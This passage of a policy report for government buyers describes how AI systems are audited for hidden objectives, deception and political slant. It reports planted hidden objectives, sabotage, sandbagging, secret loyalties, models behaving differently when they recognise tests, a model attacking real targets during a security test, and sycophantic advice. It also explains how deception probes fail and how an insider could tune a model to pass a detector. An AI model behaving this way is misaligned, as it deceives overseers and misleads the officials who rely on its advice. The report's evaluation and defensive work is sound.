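Their inventory has 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, including the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 and India's AI guidelines. The other four are for comparison and include a vetoed Californian bill and the developers' own safety frameworks. Three entries are red and sixteen are amber. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit whose claims are mostly limited to properties such as robustness and bias, is partly green. The remaining entry, a UN resolution, has no colour.

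The inventory is weaker evidence than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their colours also don't always follow from their definition. SB-53 requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk, and the accepted evidence is the developer's own tests and documents, which are at the low end of the access scale. But Seth and Sankarapu colour it red because they think a meaningful report would have to rule out hidden objectives and similar dangers. That is a reasonable view of what the law should achieve, but their description of the reporting duty doesn't mention hidden objectives.

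A department's supplier can comply fully with such a law even if no one outside the company has checked the model for a hidden objective.

### Four teams and a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, without telling them what it was.

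The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model tried to give answers it expected a reward model to score highly, whether or not they helped the user.

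Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts that drew out information the model normally concealed, and examined its internals with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, into thousands of patterns that researchers can try to label.

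Seth and Sankarapu cite the result as evidence for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. That is only partly fair, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. The experiment doesn't show how well a team would have done with the weights alone. A department's auditor might well lack those documents, since suppliers guard their training data closely and a saboteur might have removed the incriminating part.

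Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, and found the replica's flaws harder to detect without examining its internals. In the original study, testers had the model continue a passage about "the assistant" instead of replying as the assistant, and 11.4 per cent of samples revealed something about the flaws. That method and a similar one almost never worked on the replica once it had been trained to resist questioning.

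Using an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a pattern that was active when the replica exploited quite different flaws, for example by recommending films, urging people to vote or adding needless decimal places. But the pattern was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They did not run a contest with the replica, so they don't know whether the pattern would have led a team to the objective.

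### Easier and harder audits since then

Later experiments suggest that success depends mostly on how hard the model tries to hide its objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to conceal the sabotage. A human auditor working with an automated auditor had two hours to tell them from two harmless versions, and classified all five correctly.

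Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall summary. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. An official who receives an audit report should therefore ask to see the worst transcripts as well as the averages.

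In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors did badly at identifying models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. One team made five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to tell which. According to *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly when they could question the models and use deception detectors, and two when they could also fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. With only one auditing team, the result can't give a reliable failure rate, but it casts doubt on the methods. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, but they warn against counting that as success.

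Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One of these behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, would particularly worry the foreign ministry. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

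The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised that to 58.0 per cent by giving the model varied text fragments to continue, without the usual chat format. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but ordinary chat windows don't support it.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The easiest models had learned it from documents that described it. The hardest, which a competent attacker would presumably choose, had learned it from example conversations, and their later training had both penalised confessions and rewarded discretion. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded on these hardest models only 22.2 per cent of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

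These percentages may understate what auditors can do today, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working to a fixed budget. But the test was also generous in allowing ten guesses and in including only models that had something to find. Because the investigator always had to submit ten guesses, it couldn't report that a model was clean, so the results don't measure false alarms.

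*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that small planted loyalties have already gone undetected in tests that examined only a model's answers.

### Probes that read a model's internal numbers

If a model's answers can mislead, an auditor might look for signs of deception in its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which works in four steps:

1. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers from a model.
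2. They record the model's activations at one layer of its calculations for each answer.
3. They fit a weighted sum, score = w · a + b, where a is the list of activations and w and b are numbers chosen so that deceptive answers get high scores.
4. They set a threshold for raising an alarm, usually by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Seth and Sankarapu cite. Its probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of honest answers. The researchers needed access to the model's weights and activations to run the probes, as well as to labelled examples set aside for testing. Seth and Sankarapu say outside evaluators working under current laws do not have that access.

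*AgentDecept* (2026) obtained much lower detection rates from a probe for outright falsification, even though the probe scored 0.979 on AUROC, the usual summary measure. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms on neutral material, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.

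The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because the deceptive cases came from Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed recordings of the cases. A probe on Gemini's own activations might have done better. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and a low detection rate when false alarms have to be rare.

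It also gives a reason to doubt that probes would catch a corrupted briefing. When the target included concealment and evasion as well as falsification, the detection rate fell to 35.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The heart-patient briefing contained no false sentences and misled by omission. A model trained from the start to leave out comparison groups might not represent the omission internally as deception, and a deception probe would then have nothing to detect.

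### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Even a very good detector's results are easy to misread when few models are compromised. Suppose that a detector catches 95 per cent of compromised models and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 is compromised. Out of 100,000 models, 100 would be compromised and 99,900 would be clean.

- The detector raises 95 correct alarms and misses 5 compromised models.
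- It also raises 999 false alarms and passes 98,901 clean models.

An alarm is correct in 95 cases out of 1,094, or about 9 per cent of the time. It is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 0.1 per cent to almost 9 per cent. That justifies delaying approval and investigating further, but not accusing the supplier. If a second detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, also raised an alarm, the two alarms together would be correct about 90 per cent of the time.

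Of the 98,906 models that pass the test, 5 are compromised, or about 1 in 20,000. That is well below the 1 in 1,000 that the health minister's office could tolerate, but it assumes that the detector still catches 95 per cent of compromised models when the attacker knows about the test. An attacker inside the supplier could run the detector before release and keep adjusting the model until it passed. The table lowers the detection rate and keeps false alarms at 1 per cent.

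| Compromised models that the detector catches | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk remaining after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 19% | 2% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the detector flags compromised and clean models equally often, so its result does not help distinguish them. The department could not tell from the detector's output that it had moved from the first row to the last, because both give a clean result almost every time. The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also an assumption.

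The department also cannot simply put the published probe figures into this calculation, because they describe individual answers and approval concerns a whole model. With false alarms on 1 per cent of answers, a clean model would set off about 30 alarms over 3,000 test questions. The probe would have nothing to detect in a model with a backdoor if the test questions never triggered it.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when they tested detectors on answers. They set up small models to show ten kinds of manipulation, including commercial and political, on chosen topics. They made the manipulation obvious to give the detectors the best possible conditions. But when manipulated answers were as rare as they would probably be in real use, either false alarms far outnumbered correct detections or the detectors missed too many manipulated answers.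 Srivastav and colleagues conclude that auditors need either an extremely low false-alarm rate or a good idea of which kind of manipulation to look for. Auditors can use a threat table to decide which kinds to look for.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model may state its suspicion in its written reasoning, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its activations. This matters for hidden objectives because a model that can recognise a test has the information it would need to behave well only during tests.

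*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that leading models have become more aware of tests as they have become more capable. Anthropic's investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were the most situationally aware of its recent models.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested helps it conceal an aim only if the suspicion arises more often in tests than in ordinary work. If the model suspects a test just as often when drafting a real briefing, it cannot use the suspicion to tell the two apart.

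Anthropic has also tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In its automated audits, investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a reader who doesn't know the direction of the effect can't tell which way to correct the audit's conclusions.

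Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model believed nothing was real. A department should be wary of a supplier who explains away a poor result by saying the model knew it was a test.

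Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that a deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless until its release. It recommends giving outside evaluators *white-box access* to a model's weights and activations. They could then look for signs that the model suspects a test without saying so, or alter the activations while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes, as testers did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it is one of the evaluators that would gain access, but the reasoning is sound.

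Overseeing models seems to be getting harder. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how audits before release could lose their value. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

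Unlike a general evaluator, a department can test the model with real requests from its own archive, including their untidy attachments and half-finished sentences. These should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. They would not help against a backdoor that only one subject triggers, because the model can pass tests on every other subject without recognising them as tests.

### Whether interpretability can close the gap

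Optimists argue that a lie must leave some trace in the numbers that produce it. Besides the 2025 experiment and the probe results, they can point to a study of reasoning models, also cited by Seth and Sankarapu, in which probes showed that a model's internal intention to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning. Someone reading only the answer would not have seen this drop. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used a related method to detect suspicions that the model may not have stated.

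Some interpretability researchers are themselves sceptical. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more limited, practical uses of interpretability. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines. One reason is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

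The results in *AuditBench* mostly favour the sceptics. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but the best tools that worked from the outside did better. On models whose training had penalised confessions, the internal tools lowered success by three or four percentage points on average. One of them, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, led models to admit to misconduct they did not engage in, and the investigator then wasted effort on false leads.

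Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards regulating AI, which a government would want to know about in a tool that advises on technology policy. In one set of 16 trials, the investigator found it once using chat and eight times using a sparse autoencoder that highlighted patterns related to regulation. However, the investigator found it 15 times with each of two tools that worked from the outside. These planted behaviours may also be easier to find internally than real ones would be, because brief fine-tuning tends to leave a compact trace.

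Seth and Sankarapu themselves take a middle position: that interpretability is necessary for these claims but not yet mature enough to support them. They propose a trial in which a supplier backs a specific claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that detects when a request involves the behaviour in question;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model and shows that the behaviour depends on them;
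- a comparison showing that the internal pattern appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier would then reproduce all three kinds of evidence on secure computers, keeping the model's weights on those machines, and would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence. Requiring three kinds makes it harder for a supplier to train a model simply to satisfy a probe.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a check for hidden objectives. It covers only claims that a verifier can settle using a prepared set of examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, so it would leave out the claim that prompted the paper. It also sets a minimum AUROC of 0.95 for the probe. The probe in *AgentDecept* would have met that minimum while missing four in five deceptive cases at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. A minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm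 rate would be a better requirement.

Developers with full access combine several methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and audits. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is legitimate if they can fail for different reasons, but a model that recognised tests could undermine more than one at once. The report lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among its limitations.

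The claim is also narrower than a foreign ministry needs. Anthropic argues that misalignment appearing only in particular contexts, which would include a loyalty triggered by one country, has low expected harm, but does not argue that it is absent. It treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and also rates that risk as low.

Banerjee and Aarne consider model auditing underdeveloped, whether auditors examine a model's internals or only its answers, and later evidence supports this view. White-box access to the internals is still worth having because it gives auditors leads they could not get from answers. But a department should not accept "no hidden objective" as a finding from either kind of test.

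Before the auditors examine the real model, the department could have someone prepare ten similar models, five with a planted hidden loyalty and five without, and see how many the auditors classify correctly. If the auditors find four of the five planted loyalties, raise no false alarms on the clean models, and then find nothing in the real one, the audit report can state those results, along with how the loyalties were planted and what access the auditors had. Five planted models are too few for a precise detection rate, and a real attacker may be better at hiding a loyalty than whoever prepared the test models. Even so, the test would give the official approving the system a rough idea of how often these auditors miss a hidden loyalty.

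## Testing policy and political advice for slant and instability

A department can test whether ministers from two parties would get the same evidence about a hospital scheme from an AI system. Most policy questions, such as "should we extend the scheme?", have no list of correct answers to check against, so testers can compare the system's answers with one another. They change one thing that shouldn't matter, such as the minister's party, and see whether the substance of the advice changes.

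### Five comparisons

Testers should decide which parts of the advice have to stay the same before they read the answers, because otherwise they can explain away almost any difference. A briefing for a finance minister can reasonably give more space to cost than one for a health minister, and a recommendation can change if the two ministers have different goals. The facts, the strength of the evidence and the list of workable options should not change.

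| Comparison | Example | What a difference can reveal | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Ask for the same sanctions briefing ten times | How much the advice varies by chance | A slant that appears every time |
| Vary the wording | Ask for "the main arguments", then "the key considerations" | Sensitivity to phrasing | A slant that survives every wording |
| Swap a name | Change the party, minister or source, and nothing else | Advice that flatters the reader or prejudges the source | A slant that affects every name equally |
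| Reverse the framing | Ask why the scheme should continue, then why it should close | Whether the system accepts the premise of a question | Evidence that the system leaves out of both answers |
| Compare independent models | Give the same file to models from two developers | Omissions and opinions peculiar to one model | Faults that the models share |

The repeats provide a baseline for the other comparisons. If two in ten briefings omit the nurse visits when the requests are identical, the same rate after a change of minister is no evidence that the minister made a difference. Each request should also start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may keep its new ones consistent with them.

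### Eight ways of sorting parliamentary questions

The effect of repeating and rewording requests is easiest to measure on a task that has reference answers. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions for the Comparative Agendas Project, a research database. Yorke compared eight configurations that a sensible department might choose. The default included full topic descriptions and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, added an instruction to reason first, or stated which period the questions came from.

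The eight configurations matched the human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of questions, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. A department that looked only at accuracy would have considered them interchangeable, even though the label depended on the configuration for 24.3 per cent of questions.

Chance explains part of the variation. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of labels on average, even with the randomness setting at zero. The other configurations disagreed with the default on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent. But Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between without renaming it.

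The same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, but international affairs overtook government operations in three of them. A minister who asked what Parliament raised most often would have got an answer that depended on which configuration someone else had chosen.

When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, though no labels changed. The filter had removed the harder questions, including half of those about public lands. A supplier could truthfully quote the higher figure, so a buyer should ask which cases the supplier left out.

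Yorke also tried a rule that sends an answer to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score is below 0.99. It flagged 36.0 per cent of the default's answers, and between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent across the eight configurations. It flagged the fewest for the configuration that reasoned step by step, because nearly every score there was close to 1, even for labels that disagreed with the human coders. The software may have read those scores before the model reached its final answer, so they may be a poor measure of the model's confidence. A department that used this rule with that configuration would send its reviewers almost no answers, despite promising human review of doubtful ones.

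### Why agreement is not correctness

All eight configurations gave the same answer on 908 questions, and on 191 of these (21 per cent) that answer differed from the human coders' answer.

If eight advisers are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all eight are wrong about the same question is 0.3⁸, about 1 in 15,000. In a set of 1,200 questions, that would probably not happen once. But Yorke's eight configurations were one model with eight sets of instructions, so they shared most of their mistakes. Repeating or rewording a question exposes only the errors that vary between answers.

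Some of the 191 may be the human coders' mistakes, or questions with two reasonable labels. In 2006 an MP asked the prime minister to help women fleeing violent partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The coders labelled the question law and crime. Five configurations gave the same label, and the other three gave social welfare. Yorke doesn't claim to know which label was right in such cases, and describes the experiment as exploratory because it covers one task and one model.

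Comparing models from different developers is a better check, but the models can share a slant, which the comparison won't reveal. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how probable ten models rated the texts of political parties in 37 languages. The models assigned lower probabilities to texts from far-right and nationalist parties than to those from social-democratic parties. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026), most of eight models from Google and Alibaba leaned towards the libertarian left on average.

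Disagreement between models is more useful, because an official can use it to identify which claims to look up in the file. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that models often took opposing sides on contested subjects.

### The person who merges the themes

Two summaries can differ without either being wrong, because someone has to choose the categories. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) describes a Cambridge study that analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways.

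| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | The standard for depth, including assumptions that the texts left unstated |
| A statistical model that finds words occurring together | 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations |
| A custom version of GPT-4 that followed a written protocol, with analysts developing the themes | 713 codes (labels for passages), each with a quotation, and 12 themes |
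| A script that sent each document to a GPT model separately | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes reduced to nine |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but the AI models missed important context. The script's nine themes depended on criteria the researchers wrote for merging codes, even though the script looked the most automatic. Turobov and Coyle write, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". In a summary of 3,000 consultation responses, for example, an objection about the cost to small shops could disappear when someone merges it into "economic impact". A department can test for this by merging the same codes under a second set of reasonable criteria and checking whether any major objection disappears.

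### Swapping the politician

In a test AlgorithmWatch published in April 2026, a model gave opposite verdicts on AI regulation to two German politicians' offices. The testers posed as a policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing in Germany and asked the model to answer an email from each office. Each reply had to say whether the evidence better supported strong regulation of AI or caution about regulating it. The model chose strong regulation for the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and caution for the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. It reported medium confidence both times, although both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

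The evidence can't favour both positions, so at least one office received bad advice. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the politician's name. Esken's email said her office worried about powerful incumbents, while Merz's said his office worried about compliance costs. The instructions also told the model to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. Separating these influences would take at least four versions, pairing each name with each worry.

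AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small and preliminary, and it did not measure how often such reversals happen. Similar swaps sometimes made no difference, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a particular answer.

A larger study, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), did separate who the user is from what the user thinks. It tested 13 models for sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to the user's views, using 450 scenarios about US policy. Requests included a description of the user's political type, an opinion, both or neither. Three AI judges then scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

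Every model shifted its answers towards the position it inferred from the user's political type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards opinions that users stated, but the models that responded most to political type tended to respond least to stated opinions. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave answers that differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning users, yet it moved slightly away from stated opinions. A department that tested it only with stated opinions would have missed that 15.8-point gap.

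The judges also recorded how often an answer left out one side's facts or arguments, the same fault as in the heart-patient briefing. This happened in 9 per cent of answers when the model was given no information about the user, 20 per cent when it was given the user's political type, 28 per cent when it was given an opinion and 39 per cent when it was given both. Telling the model to adopt a political persona, including a centrist one, changed its starting position but barely reduced how far users could move it.

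The exact percentages deserve some caution because the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings in a check of 100 answers. The study also covers only single exchanges about American politics, and Fu and colleagues suspect that longer conversations would produce more sycophancy.

### Swapping the source

AlgorithmWatch also prompted a model to rate an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The same text scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's stated reason for the lower score was that the foundation opposes nuclear power, which made the attribution implausible. AlgorithmWatch calls this "coherence bias" and notes that many people would reason the other way, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be unusually strong.

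*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), by one of the researchers behind these tests, reports that the audit consisted of 26 runs on two models and that the ratings did not change in eight of those runs. The model usually rated every version in a single conversation, so one rating could have influenced the next. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, also presented the arguments and judged the transcripts.

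Loi's follow-up study fixed the plan in advance, put each version in a separate request and collected 2,976 ratings of six texts. Some of the clearest results came from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

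The difference between the sources changed by 0.301 from one argument to the other, so the effect of the name depended on what the argument said. If the model simply preferred College Republicans, that group would have had a similar advantage on both texts. GPT-6 Sol and two Claude models showed effects larger than 0.05, while GPT-4o showed none that large in any comparison, so a newer model is not necessarily safer in this respect.

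Hiding every source would remove the effect, but Loi argues against that. When a reader can't verify a claim, it matters who is making it and whether they have anything to lose by it. But doubt about whether the foundation made the argument shouldn't lower the score for the argument itself. A department could ask its system to judge separately whether the attribution is plausible, how reliable the source is and how good the reasoning is.

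### Swapping the country or the language

For a foreign ministry, the most important names to swap are those of countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models analyse legally equivalent conflicts when the countries involved change. Two large models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent. A tester who discards refusals as failed runs would miss this evidence.

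Alali and colleagues found that when a dispute involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. Two embassies that describe the same border incident in different languages might therefore get different assessments from one system.

These studies measure analysis and opinion, but a minister may also want advice on what to do. A ministry could test strategic advice by simulating a crisis over several rounds, repeating it with the two countries' names swapped, and recording whether the system recommends talks, sanctions or force in each round. Real countries differ in ways that properly affect the advice, such as whether they have nuclear weapons, so the ministry should also run the same crisis with invented names. It should compare the first-round recommendations separately, because each round builds on the last and a small early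 difference can grow.

### What neutral advice would be

Tests that swap names and sides measure neutrality as equal treatment. In Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which *Clash of Languages* (2026) also uses, the tester asks for help with one side of an issue and then makes a matching request for the other side. An AI judge decides whether the two answers are equally good and rates each one for refusal and hedging (how heavily it qualifies the case). Hedging matters because a system that argues one side plainly and surrounds the other with caveats is slanted, even if every caveat is true.

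Suppliers can train their models for this test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes 3,240 new pairs, modelled on Anthropic's categories, that researchers wrote to make a model more even-handed. Such training is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it makes a good score on familiar kinds of pairs less informative. A department should therefore write its own pairs, based on its own work, and keep them private until it has used them.

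Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when the evidence is unequal. A system that argued with equal confidence for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass a test of even-handedness but badly mislead a health minister. Lerner and Yvon instead propose that a fair model should assign equal probability to every party's texts. Testing for this may reveal a gap in the training text, but a model could meet the standard and still leave one party's best evidence out of a briefing.

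Whether a model appears to lean left depends on the test. Chatterjee gave a political questionnaire to eight models in 300 configurations and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly influenced where a model appeared to stand.

A department can avoid some of the dispute over slant by applying different standards to different parts of the advice. Statements of fact should follow the evidence, however lopsided it is. Where people disagree about values, the briefing should give each side's case in a form its supporters would accept, which the department can check by asking some of them. A recommendation should state the goal it assumes. People will still argue about where facts end and values begin, for instance over whether to count a family's unpaid work as a cost of treating a patient at home.

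### Who may define it

The US Office of Management and Budget's purchasing rules for federal agencies set two principles for language models. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

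Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the executive order behind these principles gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. A rule whose only example of bias comes from one side of politics would itself do badly in a swap test. Its defenders could reply that an elected government is entitled to decide what its own tools promote, just as it directs its civil servants. That argument is fair for goals and recommendations but much weaker for evidence, because facts such as whether readmissions fell don't depend on who won the election.

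The rules also require less testing than their wording suggests. OMB requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation about the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also request the results of bias tests (OMB gives prompt pairs as an example), but they can comply without seeing any.

GSA's standard contract clause changed repeatedly during 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March draft named DEI and asked contractors for "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft removed the reference to DEI and required contractors to "ensure" compliance. The version that took effect in October drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers, Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition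 policy for new contracts* (2026). But this version lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Also in October, the Pentagon told its buyers that the White House principles are mandatory, and let each part of the department tailor the contract wording.

A government that defines bias and controls the test questions could treat unwelcome advice as biased. It would be safer to give both responsibilities to a body the minister doesn't control, such as a national audit office, and to have people from opposing parties write the questions. Publishing the questions and answers after each round of testing would let outsiders challenge the findings.

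### A paired test with forty decisions

Suppose the health department wants to know whether its system gives ministers from two parties the same evidence. It collects the files from forty past decisions. For each decision, an analyst who hasn't seen any AI briefing writes down the most important evidence against the proposal.

The testers request three briefings on each decision, two for a minister from Party A and one for a minister from Party B, and change nothing else. They remove the party names from the 120 briefings. A reader who doesn't know which party each briefing was written for marks whether it includes the analyst's evidence.

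| Comparison | Pairs that differ | How they split |
|---|---|---|
| Party A, first run and second run | 5 of 40 | The first run alone omits the evidence 3 times, the second alone 2 times |
| Party A (first run) and Party B | 14 of 40 | The Party A briefing alone omits it 12 times, the Party B briefing alone 2 times |

The first row measures instability, since nothing changed between the two runs. In the second row, the evidence of slant is the uneven split. If the party made no difference, each of the 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

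2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 0.013

or about 1.3 per cent. The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 14 tosses can give 14, 13 or 12 heads. The system omitted the evidence for Party A more often by (12 − 2) ÷ 40, or 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 42 points. If the 14 pairs had split seven and seven, the department would have had an unstable system but no evidence that it favoured either party.

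Forty decisions are enough to find a large slant but not a small one. At least six pairs must differ, all in the same direction, before the probability of getting that result by chance falls below 5 per cent. A slant that removes the evidence from one Party A briefing in fifty would produce, on average, fewer than one differing pair in forty decisions, and the department would need about 300 decisions to expect six. The department should also choose its main comparison in advance, because if it tries twenty different swaps, about one will probably fall below 5 per cent by chance.

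The department could not tell from this result whether the slant came from training text, flattery or someone deliberately planting it. It could first try to reduce the slant by leaving the minister's name and party out of every request, although the system might still infer them from the file. It should then repeat the test on forty new decisions, because a fix that works on the first forty may not work on others.

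## Checking legal research before it is relied on

Legal research is easier to check than policy advice because a legal memo cites its sources. If a memo relies on a court decision, a clerk can read the judgment. But checking the citations won't reveal relevant law that the memo left out, which an official also needs to know about.

### How a legal research tool writes a memo

Suppose a police chief wants to know how long officers may keep a suspect's phone. Most specialist tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a body of law and a language model drafts an answer from the results.

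1. The software turns the question into a search. A keyword search favours documents that share unusual words with the question. A search by meaning converts texts into lists of numbers and looks for those closest to the question's.
2. The software ranks the passages it finds in statutes and judgments, and passes the top few to the model.
3. The model writes a memo from those passages and adds citations.
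4. Some products then run the citations through a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case.

A general chatbot that isn't searching skips the first two steps, so it can produce a convincing name, court and year for a case that never existed.

The memo on the phone could fail in four ways:

- It cites an invented case.
- It cites a real case for something the court did not decide. Perhaps the judges were discussing computers that officers had seized under a different power.
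- It relies on a judgment that a higher court has since overruled.
- It cites three sound cases that let the police keep the phone and leaves out a later one that required a fresh warrant.

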